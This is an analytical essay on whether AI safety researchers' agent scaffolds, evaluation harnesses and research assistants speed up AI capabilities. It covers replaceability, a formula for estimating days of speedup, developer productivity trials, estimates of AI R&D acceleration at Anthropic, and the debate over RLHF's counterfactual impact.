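# Would the tools have been built anyway? Agent frameworks, evaluation harnesses and research assistants made by AI safety researchers

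## The claim and what it assumes

AI safety research is the study of how to prevent artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, accident or a loss of human control. Much of it consists of experiments on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These experiments need software, so safety researchers have written frameworks that turn a language model into an agent, programs that test models, and assistants that take over parts of a researcher's work. Little of this software is specific to safety. A company trying to make its models more capable can use the same code, and can do so freely if the code is open source.

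Some people in the field worry that such tools bring powerful AI closer and leave less time to prepare for it. The usual answer is that frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable models) and open-source developers would have built the tools anyway. Nobody can directly observe what would have happened if the safety researchers had not built them, so this claim depends heavily on its assumptions.

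### What the tools do

On its own, a language model takes in text, puts out one answer and stops, and it has no memory between calls. A scaffold is the code around the model that lets it act in steps, use tools and keep track of a task. When a programmer wants a bug fixed, for example, the scaffold sends the model the request and a list of available tools. The model outputs an instruction to open a certain file. The scaffold opens the file, sends back the contents and prompts the model for the next step, repeating this process until the job is finished or the budget runs out. Anthropic's Claude Code is a scaffold of this sort. Some people call the whole thing an "agent framework" or "agent harness", while Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) separates the "scaffolding" (instructions, tool descriptions) from the "harness" (the loop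 that runs the model) and notes that usage varies.

Safety researchers need good scaffolds because a model tested without one can look less dangerous than it is. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, advises evaluators to use the best scaffold available, with at least step-by-step reasoning, a command line, and some way to handle tasks too long to fit in the model's context window. Users of a released model will try many such additions, and someone who stole the model could also retrain it. METR also tells evaluators to fix failures unrelated to underlying ability, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions or an agent that submits its answer unchecked with plenty of budget left. Each fix makes the measurement more accurate, but it also improves the agent, which is what a product team wants.

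An evaluation harness is software that runs a model on a set of tasks, scores the answers and records the results. The tasks and their scoring rules make up a task suite. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes an agent that has to fix a login system that mishandles empty passwords. The harness gives the agent the task and the tools. It then runs tests that submit an empty password, checks the security log for a blocked attempt, runs standard code-checking programs and has a language model grade the code's quality. Because a model's output varies from run to run, evaluators repeat the task several times.

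An evaluation harness running the login task can show a product team whether last week's change helped, and the same harness can measure a dangerous capability if the task is replaced with one about breaking into a server. Anthropic says good evaluations are commercially valuable because a team that has them can move to a new model in days while its competitors need weeks, and because the scores give researchers something to optimise. Evaluation has even more in common with training. According to Hugging Face, the loop that takes a model through test scenarios follows the same pattern as the loop that takes it through training episodes. The difference is that the software records the score in testing and uses it to update the model in training.

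A research assistant is an AI system that does part of a researcher's work, such as finding papers, writing code or running experiments. A safety team at Anthropic described one in August 2026. Each copy of the assistant searches the literature, proposes a method for correcting one kind of failure in a model, trains that model for about half an hour on a single chip, tests it on safety benchmarks and tries again. The team built it because human time was limiting the research. The same process should still work if tests of programming skill replaced the safety benchmarks.

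Many safety researchers accept that overlap because they expect to need AI's help. Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation group Apollo Research argues in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025) that capabilities work will be automated in any case, that safety work is already neglected by comparison, and that people will struggle to make superhuman systems safe without AI assistance. In Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, describes the fear as humanity getting "left in the dust". The overlap remains, particularly in automated research. *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) contrasts such research with applications that are peripheral to AI progress, such as automated negotiation, because research gains in one area may spill over into another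 and have a nontrivial effect on how soon powerful AI arrives.

### Where the claim comes up

In August 2024 a few early-career researchers announced Aether, a new group that would study the safety of language model agents. The announcement, *Apply to Aether Independent LLM Agent Safety Research Group*, described a core team of four to six people working for seven months on about $25,000 each. Its list of possible projects included more sophisticated scaffolds modelled on human cognition. One commenter thought that project "pretty risky" unless the group was very good at keeping secrets or had a specific reason to expect the designs to be safer. Another commenter took the opposite view, arguing that companies were investing hundreds of millions in agent research, so Aether was quite unlikely to discover something dangerous that others would not. The commenter gave no source for that figure,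 but even a much smaller one would far exceed the $150,000 at most that Aether was hoping for.

The strongest version of the claim is that safety researchers who build these tools speed up the development of more capable models by almost nothing. On this view, frontier labs and open-source developers want the tools for commercial reasons, have more money and engineers, and are often building their own versions before a safety group releases anything. If the safety group had done nothing, the people building more capable models would have had an equivalent within weeks, and many would have preferred it. Meanwhile, the safety researchers gain a tool that they need and understand well.

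The comment about Aether also makes a separate argument that is easy to confuse with this one. The commenter wrote that the intelligence of the underlying model and the computing power available to run it are what hold agents back. If so, a new scaffold would accelerate little even if nobody else would ever have built it. That may be right, but it is a view about how much scaffolds matter and doesn't support the idea that others would have built one.

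A clearer statement appears in the comments on *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), a post by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who supported the evaluation project that became METR. One commenter called counterfactuality "the main top-level node" of the debate and gave the example of ChaosGPT, an agent whose anonymous creator had instructed it to destroy humanity. The commenter argued that if people were going to build ChaosGPT soon anyway, imitating it first, carefully and in a controlled environment, was straightforwardly good. Building a better version than users would have tried, or building it much sooner, was probably a bad idea. The commenter conceded that nobody knows in advance what others will try, which leaves a grey zone. Most of the tools that safety groups have released fall in that zone.

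The general term for this is replaceability, the degree to which others would have supplied an equally good tool equally soon. The idea is familiar from careers advice. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), a post from a charity that advises people on socially useful work, illustrates it with a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If another surgeon would have taken the job, the true effect of taking it is fewer than 100 lives saved. The charity had used this reasoning as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs, and in the post it apologises for having made the reasoning sound simpler than it is. Replaceability shows only that the true effect is smaller than the apparent one. The true effect might be half the apparent one, so a job that appears to do a lot of harm could still do a lot after the adjustment.

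A surgeon's post has a single holder, so whoever takes it displaces the next candidate, whereas two evaluation harnesses can exist side by side. This makes equivalents easier to find for software than in the careers case, though it does not show when they would have arrived.

Replaceability has to apply to benefits as well as harms. Aether's founders told applicants that the group's impact "could be very counterfactual", since the project would not exist by default and they could choose neglected questions. This is compatible with the hundreds-of-millions argument if the safety findings are neglected and the scaffolds are not, but anyone who holds both views needs a separate argument for each.

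### Four premises, and what would refute them

The claim is fully true only if other developers had the motive and skill to build the tool, and would have finished at about the same time with a version about as good and as widely available.

Other developers had a clear motive to build some of these tools. Anthropic reports that the team behind Bolt, an AI product for building apps, built its own evaluation system in three months, and that Descript, which makes a video-editing agent, also built evaluations. But both companies already had an agent to improve, so their example is weak evidence about the years when hardly anybody sold one. It would count against the premise if able developers went a long time without building a tool they could have built, or if they gained a motive only after the safety group released its version. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt point out that demonstrating an application's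 value can change everyone else's incentives. If that happened, the safety group is partly responsible for the many imitators that followed.

For frontier labs, skill looks like the safest of the assumptions. When METR published baseline agents with its guidelines, it wrote that it expected labs to have "significantly better agents", with better browsing, better use of images and more computation behind each action. METR had not measured this, but it was in a good position to judge. Evidence against the assumption would be a rival that tried and produced something clearly worse, or a lab that caught up only by hiring the safety group's staff or adopting its code. 80,000 Hours similarly observes that employers often find the top candidate much better than the next, and sometimes cannot fill the post at all.

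Timing is harder to assess, because "anyway" could mean a week later or a decade later. A tool's lead time is the time between its release and the date when an equivalent would have existed without it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt want to speed up beneficial applications, and they worry that market forces will cancel out their efforts by displacing work that companies would have done. They think the market might take a year or two to adjust. The same adjustment could offset the acceleration that a safety group fears causing, but with the same delay, and a year is a long time in this field.

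A long gap between a tool's release and the first independent equivalent would be evidence against the premise about timing, but the gap is an imprecise measure of lead time. It overstates the lead time if developers dropped plans for their own tool after seeing a good free one, and understates it if they copied the free tool. Dated evidence that independent work was already under way before the release is more informative than the gap.

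The premise about quality and availability concerns the net gain, which is how much better a tool is than the best alternative its users would otherwise have had. This gain can differ between groups of users. If a lab keeps a scaffold to itself, a safety group that publishes a comparable one gives the lab's rivals and open-source developers something new, even if the lab learns nothing. A commenter on Christiano's post suspected that scaffolds seemed valuable partly because of an "access gap", since OpenAI could get most of the same performance by training the model further, while outsiders have to rely on elaborate code around it. The premise would be refuted by trials in which users with access to both tools do measurably better with the safety group's version, or by evidence that the supposed equivalent never left the company that built it.

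The full claim requires all four premises to be true. Someone who is 80% confident in each, and who treats them as independent, should be only about 41% confident in all four (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). In practice the right figure is higher because the premises are correlated: a company with a strong motive can usually buy skill and speed. If one premise is false, the tool may have caused some speedup, but it did not necessarily do much harm. The size of any speedup depends on the lead time and the net gain, among other things.

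### Adoption, usefulness and counterfactual effect

Arguments about particular tools often conflate three claims: that many people adopted the tool, that it was useful, and that it made a difference compared with what its users would otherwise have had. Only the third settles whether the tool accelerated anything.

A hypothetical team needs ten days to test a new model by hand, two days with a safety group's harness, and three with the best rival harness. The safety group's harness saves eight days per test compared with testing by hand, but only one day compared with the rival. If the rival becomes available six months after the safety group's harness, the team saves the full eight days on every test during those six months. These savings per test don't depend on how many other teams use the harness.

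Downloads and citations measure adoption, which can be high even for a tool that made almost no difference, because developers often settle on whatever their colleagues already use and ignore several others that would have worked. An obscure project can also have an influence that doesn't show up in download counts, if a single lab reads its code, takes the one good idea and rebuilds it privately.

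Usefulness is the easiest of the three to test in a laboratory, which may be why people rely on it too much. Under Christiano's post, one commenter asked for any natural task on which scaffolding improved performance over good prompting alone. Another offered Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft. Its developers had run ablations, removing parts of the system to see what happened, and found that the parts mattered. The first commenter accepted this as an answer. But an ablation only compares an agent with versions of itself that lack some parts, so it cannot show whether somebody else would soon have published a comparable agent.

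### Who counts as a safety researcher

A safety group is a nonprofit, government institute or team inside a lab whose stated purpose is to reduce risks from AI. METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, which develops the harness Inspect, are clear cases. Teams inside labs are less clear. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey of the field, names more than two dozen people working on safety at Google and lists Google as their funder. Their purpose qualifies them, but their employer also sells AI, and a tool they build for safety work can reach the product teams without a public release. For such a team, the "others" who might have built the tool anyway include colleagues at the same company.

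Open-source collectives are also hard to classify, because their members can have different goals. EleutherAI began in 2020 as an online group of volunteers trying to build an open counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-3. It attracted some people who wanted open models for safety research and others who simply wanted open models. Such a mix of stated purposes is a poor guide to why any one tool was built. It seems more sensible to ask who wrote a particular tool and why, and to treat the answer as a matter of degree.

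Where the line falls affects the claim. If the most likely replacement for one safety group's tool is another safety group's tool, then each group is replaceable but the safety community as a whole is not, and "someone else would have built it" does not defend the community. The commenter who put counterfactuality first warned of a related problem, that all the labs might build a dangerous agent because each expects the others to do so anyway. The commenter doubted that this problem arose for ChaosGPT, which somebody was going to build whatever the labs did. But it could well arise for a tool that only a handful of organisations can make.

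## How to estimate the speedup a tool causes

A tool's marginal speedup is how much earlier AI capabilities arrive because somebody built it, measured in days. Nobody can look this number up, but multiplying five other numbers gives a rough estimate, and each of the five has some evidence behind it:

days gained = L × a × g × u × e

Here L is the tool's lead time in days, a is the share of AI research effort that the tool applies to, g is the net gain on that work, u is the share of frontier effort in which researchers adopt the tool, and e is how effectively extra labour turns into progress when computing power is also scarce.

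### Two worked examples

The numbers in both examples are invented. In the first, a safety group releases an evaluation harness. Researchers at frontier labs spend 5% of their time testing models (a), and the harness lets them do 10% more testing per hour than the best rival would (g). A lab that adopts it therefore gets 0.5% more work from the same staff. The adopters account for 30% of frontier research (u), so research labour across the whole frontier rises by 0.15%. Progress speeds up by less, because experiments also need chips, and the supply of chips hasn't changed. If e is 0.5, progress runs 0.075% faster. An equivalent harness would have appeared after 90 days (L), so the harness puts progress ahead by 0.075% of 90 days, which is about 0.07 days, or a little over an hour and a half. The lead stops growing after day 90, because the labs would have had an equivalent by then anyway.

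The second example is a research assistant with a one-year lead. It applies to 20% of research, beats the best alternative by 25%, and reaches labs that do half of frontier research. With the same e, the result is about 4.6 days.

| Factor | Harness | Research assistant | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, lead time | 90 days | 365 days | 4.1 |
| a, share of research touched | 5% | 20% | 4 |
| g, net gain | 10% | 25% | 2.5 |
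| u, adoption | 30% | 50% | 1.7 |
| e, labour into progress | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Days gained | 0.07 | 4.6 | 68 |

Doubling any factor doubles the result, so the most uncertain factor matters most. Adoption cannot exceed 100%, and most estimates of e fall within a factor of about two of each other, but lead time could be a week or several years. The research assistant would gain 0.4 days with a 30-day lead and almost two weeks with a three-year lead. A lead time of zero makes the result zero, which is why "they would have built it anyway" is mainly a claim about lead time. A net gain of zero also makes the result zero.

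Multiplying a by g is a good approximation when gains are small. Kwa (2026) uses a standard economic model in which researchers divide their time between coding and everything else. Kwa is a METR researcher, and some colleagues there disagree with the conclusions. In the model, a small gain on coding raises total output by a × g, however well the two kinds of work substitute for each other. With large gains, substitution matters a lot. If half of the work becomes eight times faster per hour, total output rises 4.5-fold when the two kinds substitute well (an elasticity of 2) but only 2.2-fold when they substitute poorly (an elasticity of 0.5). A tool with a decent rival should rarely have a net gain near that size.

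### What the formula leaves out

The formula has no term for compounding. If better AI speeds up AI research, a small early push might grow, depending on what sets the pace later. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) models fully automated research, ignoring limits on computing power and data, with the equation dA/dt = cA^(λ−β+1). A is the quality of AI software, λ describes the returns to adding research labour, β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and c is a constant. Dividing by A gives a growth rate of cA^(λ−β), so growth speeds up as the software improves if λ is larger than β.

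In this model, the pace of progress depends only on the level AI has already reached. A tool that puts the field 4.6 days ahead therefore makes every later advance arrive 4.6 days earlier. Once research runs ten times faster than today, that 4.6-day lead is worth 46 days of progress at today's pace.

The lead shrinks if the pace of progress depends instead on things the tool barely affects. Kwa estimates that computing power triples every year, and a new harness does little to get the next data centre built sooner. If outside causes like this double the speed of progress, the field makes what used to be 4.6 days of progress in 2.3 days, so the tool's lead falls to 2.3 days.

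The formula also holds the amount of research fixed. A tool that works as a demonstration can attract money and people even if hardly anyone uses it. If it brought in 1% more research labour for a year, the gain would be 365 × 0.01 × 0.5, or about 1.8 days, on top of any gain from direct use. This is why people who have tried to estimate the effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, have reasoned from shares of people and of investment.

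A tool can also change what labs aim at. If labs start optimising for tasks that a safety group has published, AI systems may become good at those tasks sooner and at some others later, while overall progress is no faster. Whether this is good depends on the tasks, and a single number of days cannot describe the shift.

### Lead time: dates and simultaneous inventions

An open-source tool's release date is public, and so is the history of each rival's code. An investigator can list the rivals that do the same job, find out when each became usable, and check whether its developers had started before the safety group's release. If a rival was already under way and came out four months later, the safety group probably made this kind of tool available at most four months sooner, unless its release spurred the rival's developers to hurry. If every rival started after the release, the dates are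 much less informative, because the rivals may have copied the tool.

The investigator also has to decide what counts as an equivalent tool. A rival that lacks one useful feature could count as an early equivalent, leaving a small net gain for the missing feature. Or the investigator could count only a rival that has the feature, which makes the lead time L longer. Either choice is defensible, but the gain g has to match it. Pairing the longer L with the gain over having no tool at all would exaggerate the speedup considerably. Adoption also takes time, so a lab that needs two months to switch to a tool with a three-month lead benefits for only one month.

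Where dates are missing, the history of invention can give a starting guess. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. The sociologist Robert Merton later argued that such "multiples" are the normal case in science. For example, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers on the telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876.

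This literature supports the idea that somebody else would have built most tools eventually, but it is much weaker evidence of how soon. Newton and Leibniz are a standard example of a multiple, yet Newton worked out the calculus about ten years before Leibniz, which would be a very long lead for an agent framework. Lists of multiples also omit cases in which a second inventor would have succeeded but gave up on hearing of the first, and inventions that nobody else would have made for a very long time.

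### Replacement cost

Another approach is to estimate how much effort it would take to build an equivalent. Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou did this for open-source software in general in *The $9 Trillion Value Of Open Source*, a Harvard Business School working paper that the Linux Foundation sponsored. Free software has no price, so they estimated what it would cost to write again. They counted the lines of code in each program, converted lines to hours using a model of programming effort called COCOMO II, and converted hours to money using wage data from around the world. Their total is too low because they left out operating systems.

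According to Nagle's summary, reproduced in *questioning the value of open source software*, rewriting the most widely used packages once, for everybody, would cost $4.15 billion. If every company had to write its own copy of every package it uses, the cost would be $8.8 trillion, about 2,100 times as much. Heise's *Harvard study* reports that companies would then spend around 3.5 times what they now spend on software.

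For a single tool, the cost of writing it once is more relevant than the larger number, which describes a world without any open source. If a safety group had never released its harness, the rest of open source would still exist, including the harness's rivals. Suppose a competent team could write an equivalent harness in six engineer-months. A lab that wanted one badly could then have built it within a few months of deciding to, at a trivial cost by its standards. A low replacement cost therefore puts an upper limit on L, measured from the day somebody decides to build.

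The larger figure does point to an effect that the five factors miss. Even if every lab would have written its own version anyway, the release frees the people who would have written it for other work. For a lab with 1,000 technical staff, six engineer-months is about 0.18 days of the whole lab's effort, or 0.09 days of progress if e is 0.5. This is slightly more than the harness gained in the first worked example. The saving is tiny for a harness, but it would be about nine days of progress for a tool that took 50 engineers a year to write.

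Replacement cost doesn't show when someone else would have decided to build the tool. A program that takes a week to write can go unwritten for years if nobody has thought of it or seen what it is good for. Rewriting a tool also takes less work than inventing it, because the second team knows that the design works. Lines of code are a particularly bad measure of the work behind a task suite, since most of the effort goes into devising problems and checking the answers.

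The effort needed to build these tools has also been falling quickly. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. A harness that would have taken a team six months in 2022 might now take weeks, so the replaceability argument should be stronger for a tool released this year. Epoch AI, a research group, applied a small-scale version of the replacement-cost method to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by having three frontier models estimate how long one experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each change. An investigator could do the same with a safety group's code and get an answer in hours.

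### Net gain: comparisons and randomised trials

The best evidence about g comes from running two tools on the same tasks with the same model and budget, as METR has done to compare its own scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex. Such comparisons are fairly cheap for scaffolds because the software does the tasks without human participants. For a tool that helps a person, the equivalent is a randomised trial. METR ran the two most informative trials so far, both on AI coding tools.

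Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, followed 16 developers through 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The developers chose the tasks, and a random draw determined whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%.

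The trial covered early-2025 tools and developers who knew their code extremely well, so the 19% slowdown is a poor guide to the effect of current AI tools. Developers' estimates of their own speedup may still be unreliable, though. Those in the trial misjudged the effect by 39 percentage points on work they had just finished. If users of a safety group's tool report that it saves them a fifth of their time, it could actually be saving them none.

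METR (2026) started a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also been in the first trial finished tasks 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The 47 new developers were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower.

METR considers these results unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, and the drop in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made recruitment even harder. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had left some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take AI two hours and a person twenty. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Some developers worked on one task while an agent worked on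 another, and had difficulty saying how long each had taken. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* reanalyzes the data with assumptions chosen to favor high speedups, and estimates a speedup of 5% to 25%, depending on the tasks and developers.

METR compared working with AI to working without it, which measures whether AI is useful. To measure the net gain from a safety group's tool, a trial would have to randomly assign people to use either that tool or its best rival. Few people would refuse to take part over the chance of getting the second-best harness, so the selection problem should be milder. But the trial would need to be large. The interval for METR's 47 new recruits was 24 percentage points wide, and a trial with that much noise could easily miss a true net gain of 10%.

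The time saved on a task can also overstate a tool's value. Kwa notes that people at METR now generate a lot of code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a program that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks. A harness that makes testing easier will similarly lead to more tests, and the extra tests are probably less informative than those the team would have run anyway.

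### Adoption and the share of work touched

Public code shows which projects depend on a tool, and citations show which papers mention it. Both are poor measures of u, because u concerns frontier research, which mostly happens in private code. A tool could have 10,000 hobby projects depending on it and a u of almost zero. A paper may also cite a tool without using it. METR mentions that Claude Code writes about 4% of the code changes on GitHub, which is a useful count of activity but has the same weakness as a measure of u. Labs' own publications are better evidence if they name the tools used, and so are fixes that lab employees contribute to a tool's public code.

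Good data on *a* are scarcer. Kwa assumes that coding took up half of a researcher's time before AI, because that is roughly the median of what people consider reasonable. Time-use records from inside a lab would be much better. For most tools, an outsider probably can't do better than a guess within a factor of two.

### How far labour turns into progress

AI research uses several scarce inputs, and a tool usually saves only one of them. A harness that saves a researcher ten hours, for example, does not shorten the wait for chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the bottlenecks that could limit the gains from AI systems that do research: human labour for the parts of research that AI cannot yet do, and computing power for experiments, for running those systems and for training the final model.

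Kwa quotes Ryan Greenblatt's rule that research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. For small changes, the exponent on labour is e, so 1% more labour gives 0.55% more progress. For large changes, the rule implies that labour must become about 3.5 times faster to double research speed. Redwood Research's earlier *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that making labour four times faster would speed up progress 1.75-fold, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.4.

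Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gets a lower estimate by splitting the problem into two steps. Capabilities grow through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two are equally important, labour has to speed up by the square of the desired speedup in algorithms, or four to nine times after some rounding for uncertainty. For a small tool, the same assumptions put e between about 0.25 and 0.33.

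The value of e could be much lower. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data on AI companies to estimate how easily labour can replace computing power in research. The two are strong substitutes in its baseline model, but an alternative model that allows for the growing size of frontier experiments finds that they are strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution close to zero. If the alternative model is right and chips are the scarcer input, saving labour hardly helps and e is close to zero. The 0.5 in the worked examples is therefore towards the high end. With an e of 0.25, the research assistant gains 2.3 days instead of 4.6.

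These estimates apply to tools that save labour. A harness that stops failed experiments early also saves computing power, and the low values of e do not apply to that part of the gain.

### How much AI already speeds up research at frontier labs

Estimates from 2026 range from almost no speedup to more than tenfold. Much of the spread comes from comparing different quantities: how fast people write code, how much work they get done overall, and how fast AI improves as a result.

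Self-reports give the highest numbers. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent thought AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. METR's staff gave the lowest answers on value of any subgroup, possibly because they had the 2025 trial in mind. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports an average of fourfold from an internal Anthropic survey in April. By November, according to Cotra, Anthropic staff were informally reporting about twelvefold with the company's unreleased models. In April, Greenblatt guessed only 1.55-fold for labour as a whole.

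Kwa tries to avoid self-reports by starting from the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output. If coding was half of the job and nothing else got faster, total output per researcher rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or 2.83. This estimate stays between 2.75 and 3.07 whether coding substitutes badly or well for other work. If it substitutes badly, researchers will have moved much of their time from coding to other work, so they must be writing code more than 20 times faster to produce eight times as much. If it substitutes well, they will be coding almost all day, so each hour of coding can be only about four times as productive.

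A weaker point in Kwa's estimate is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Developers in METR's 2025 trial wrote more lines when they could use AI, perhaps 1.8 times as many, and correcting for that lowers the estimate from 2.83 to around 2. Kwa settles on roughly 2.5 for labour. By Greenblatt's rule, even the uncorrected 2.83 would make research only 1.77 times faster.

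The most direct estimate of overall progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

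METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses these judgments to derive a 1.7-times speedup due to AI.

METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), and including other labs' models lowers it to 1.4. Outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's own statements had been more cautious. In August the company said publicly that the speedup was "not yet" a factor of 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same document (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

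Specialists had expected a much smaller speedup. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. The most aggressive forecast Lifland and colleagues had made three months earlier gave less than a 4% chance to a speedup of 1.7 or more. If people who study the question full-time can be this far off about AI as a whole, an estimate for one harness or scaffold should have wide error bars.

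The total is still useful for checking claims about a single tool. A speedup of 1.7 over a year adds about 255 days of progress at the old pace. The research assistant in the second example speeds up frontier research by 1.25%, which adds 4.6 days. Anyone who says that one safety group's scaffold brought powerful AI forward by several months is crediting it with an effect comparable to a year's use of all the AI at a leading lab. The shares credited to each tool can add up to more than the total, because an agent needs both a model and a scaffold, and removing either would lose most of the benefit. But a lab that lost one particular scaffold would switch to another.

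## RLHF: the case where the speedup was argued in numbers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a training method, not a tool, but the argument over its counterfactual effect was probably more quantitative than any public argument over a scaffold or harness. Safety researchers at OpenAI developed the method for language models between 2017 and 2020, and the company later used it to train ChatGPT. Paul Christiano, who had helped to lead this research, defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out. Critics replied in the comments, and both sides ended up stating their claims about the speedup in weeks.

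### How safety researchers built it

A language model such as GPT-3 continues whatever text it receives, so a question may get more questions in return. To make it answer, developers have people compare several outputs for the same prompt. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict which output people prefer, and then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards outputs that score well. Chasing the score alone makes the text incoherent, so Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, subtracted a penalty for straying from the original model:

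R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the output and r is the reward model's score. π and ρ are the probabilities that the new and original models give that output, and β sets the size of the penalty.

Christiano first wrote about the approach in 2015. When he joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical. He wanted to show that it worked so that people would move on to the harder problems he expected it to run into. He considered simulating the feedback, but his manager Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, convinced him to use real people. The first project trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents. A language model prototype, also in 2017, did not look good enough to scale up.

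Geoffrey Irving started a larger team at OpenAI in 2018 to work on language models. According to Christiano, the team had to build a lot of infrastructure for them because OpenAI was developing GPT-2 at the same time. The team's 2019 paper used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. After the model was retrained on 5,000 human comparisons, people preferred its vivid descriptions to the original model's 86% of the time. Summarising went less well, because the model mostly copied whole sentences from the article even after 60,000 comparisons.

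Irving then left for DeepMind and Christiano took over. A follow-up paper brought the method close to production quality, and some of the team, eventually led by Ryan Lowe, began applying it to OpenAI's products. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the result, InstructGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write example answers and rank outputs. They preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

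John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it grew out of WebGPT, a system that answered questions by browsing the web. People want to ask follow-up questions, so the team made the next version conversational. They started from GPT-3.5, which had finished training in early 2022, and later mixed their chat data with the data for OpenAI's instruction-following models.

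### Christiano's defence

Christiano was answering the objection that RLHF made AI more useful and profitable, and so brought dangerous capabilities closer. He replied that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". In his view, training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and cruder tricks could fix many of the obvious problems. He thought RLHF would matter more as models improved, but by then it would be increasingly certain that somebody else would have done it. He added that part of the effect of holding it back would have been faster progress later.

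Christiano also argued that, by default, we should expect safety research to account for a small part of total AI progress. Safety researchers are a small fraction of the people working on AI, they aren't trying to accelerate it, and each extra person working in parallel adds less. He accepted that the details of a particular case could overturn this expectation, but thought that most critics had not looked at the details realistically.

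Long after publishing the post, he added a footnote estimating how much he had sped up AI. His "wild" guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not the top ten. He guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in 2017–2020 and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

These figures are consistent with one another. Four years is 1,461 days, so a speedup of 0.2% gains 2.9 days, 0.3% gains 4.4 days and 0.5% gains 7.3 days. If 100 people each contributed 0.3%, they would account for 30% of all progress, which is believable for a field of thousands. But the guess covers one person, and eight people wrote the 2019 paper, so the figure for the whole effort could be several times larger. It also includes training language models, which Christiano considers a better argument for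 harm than RLHF itself.

He thought doing RLHF early was worthwhile, even if others would have developed it anyway, because it let researchers start sooner on the next problems. This benefit was smaller than he had hoped. He had expected the follow-up methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, to start working on models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3. He was off by about a factor of 100. He conceded that researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches that work with smaller models.

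### Habryka's reply

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was "very confused" to read, just after ChatGPT's success, that RLHF hardly mattered. He saw RLHF as almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He argued that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, which together had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He attributed most of that effect to RLHF.

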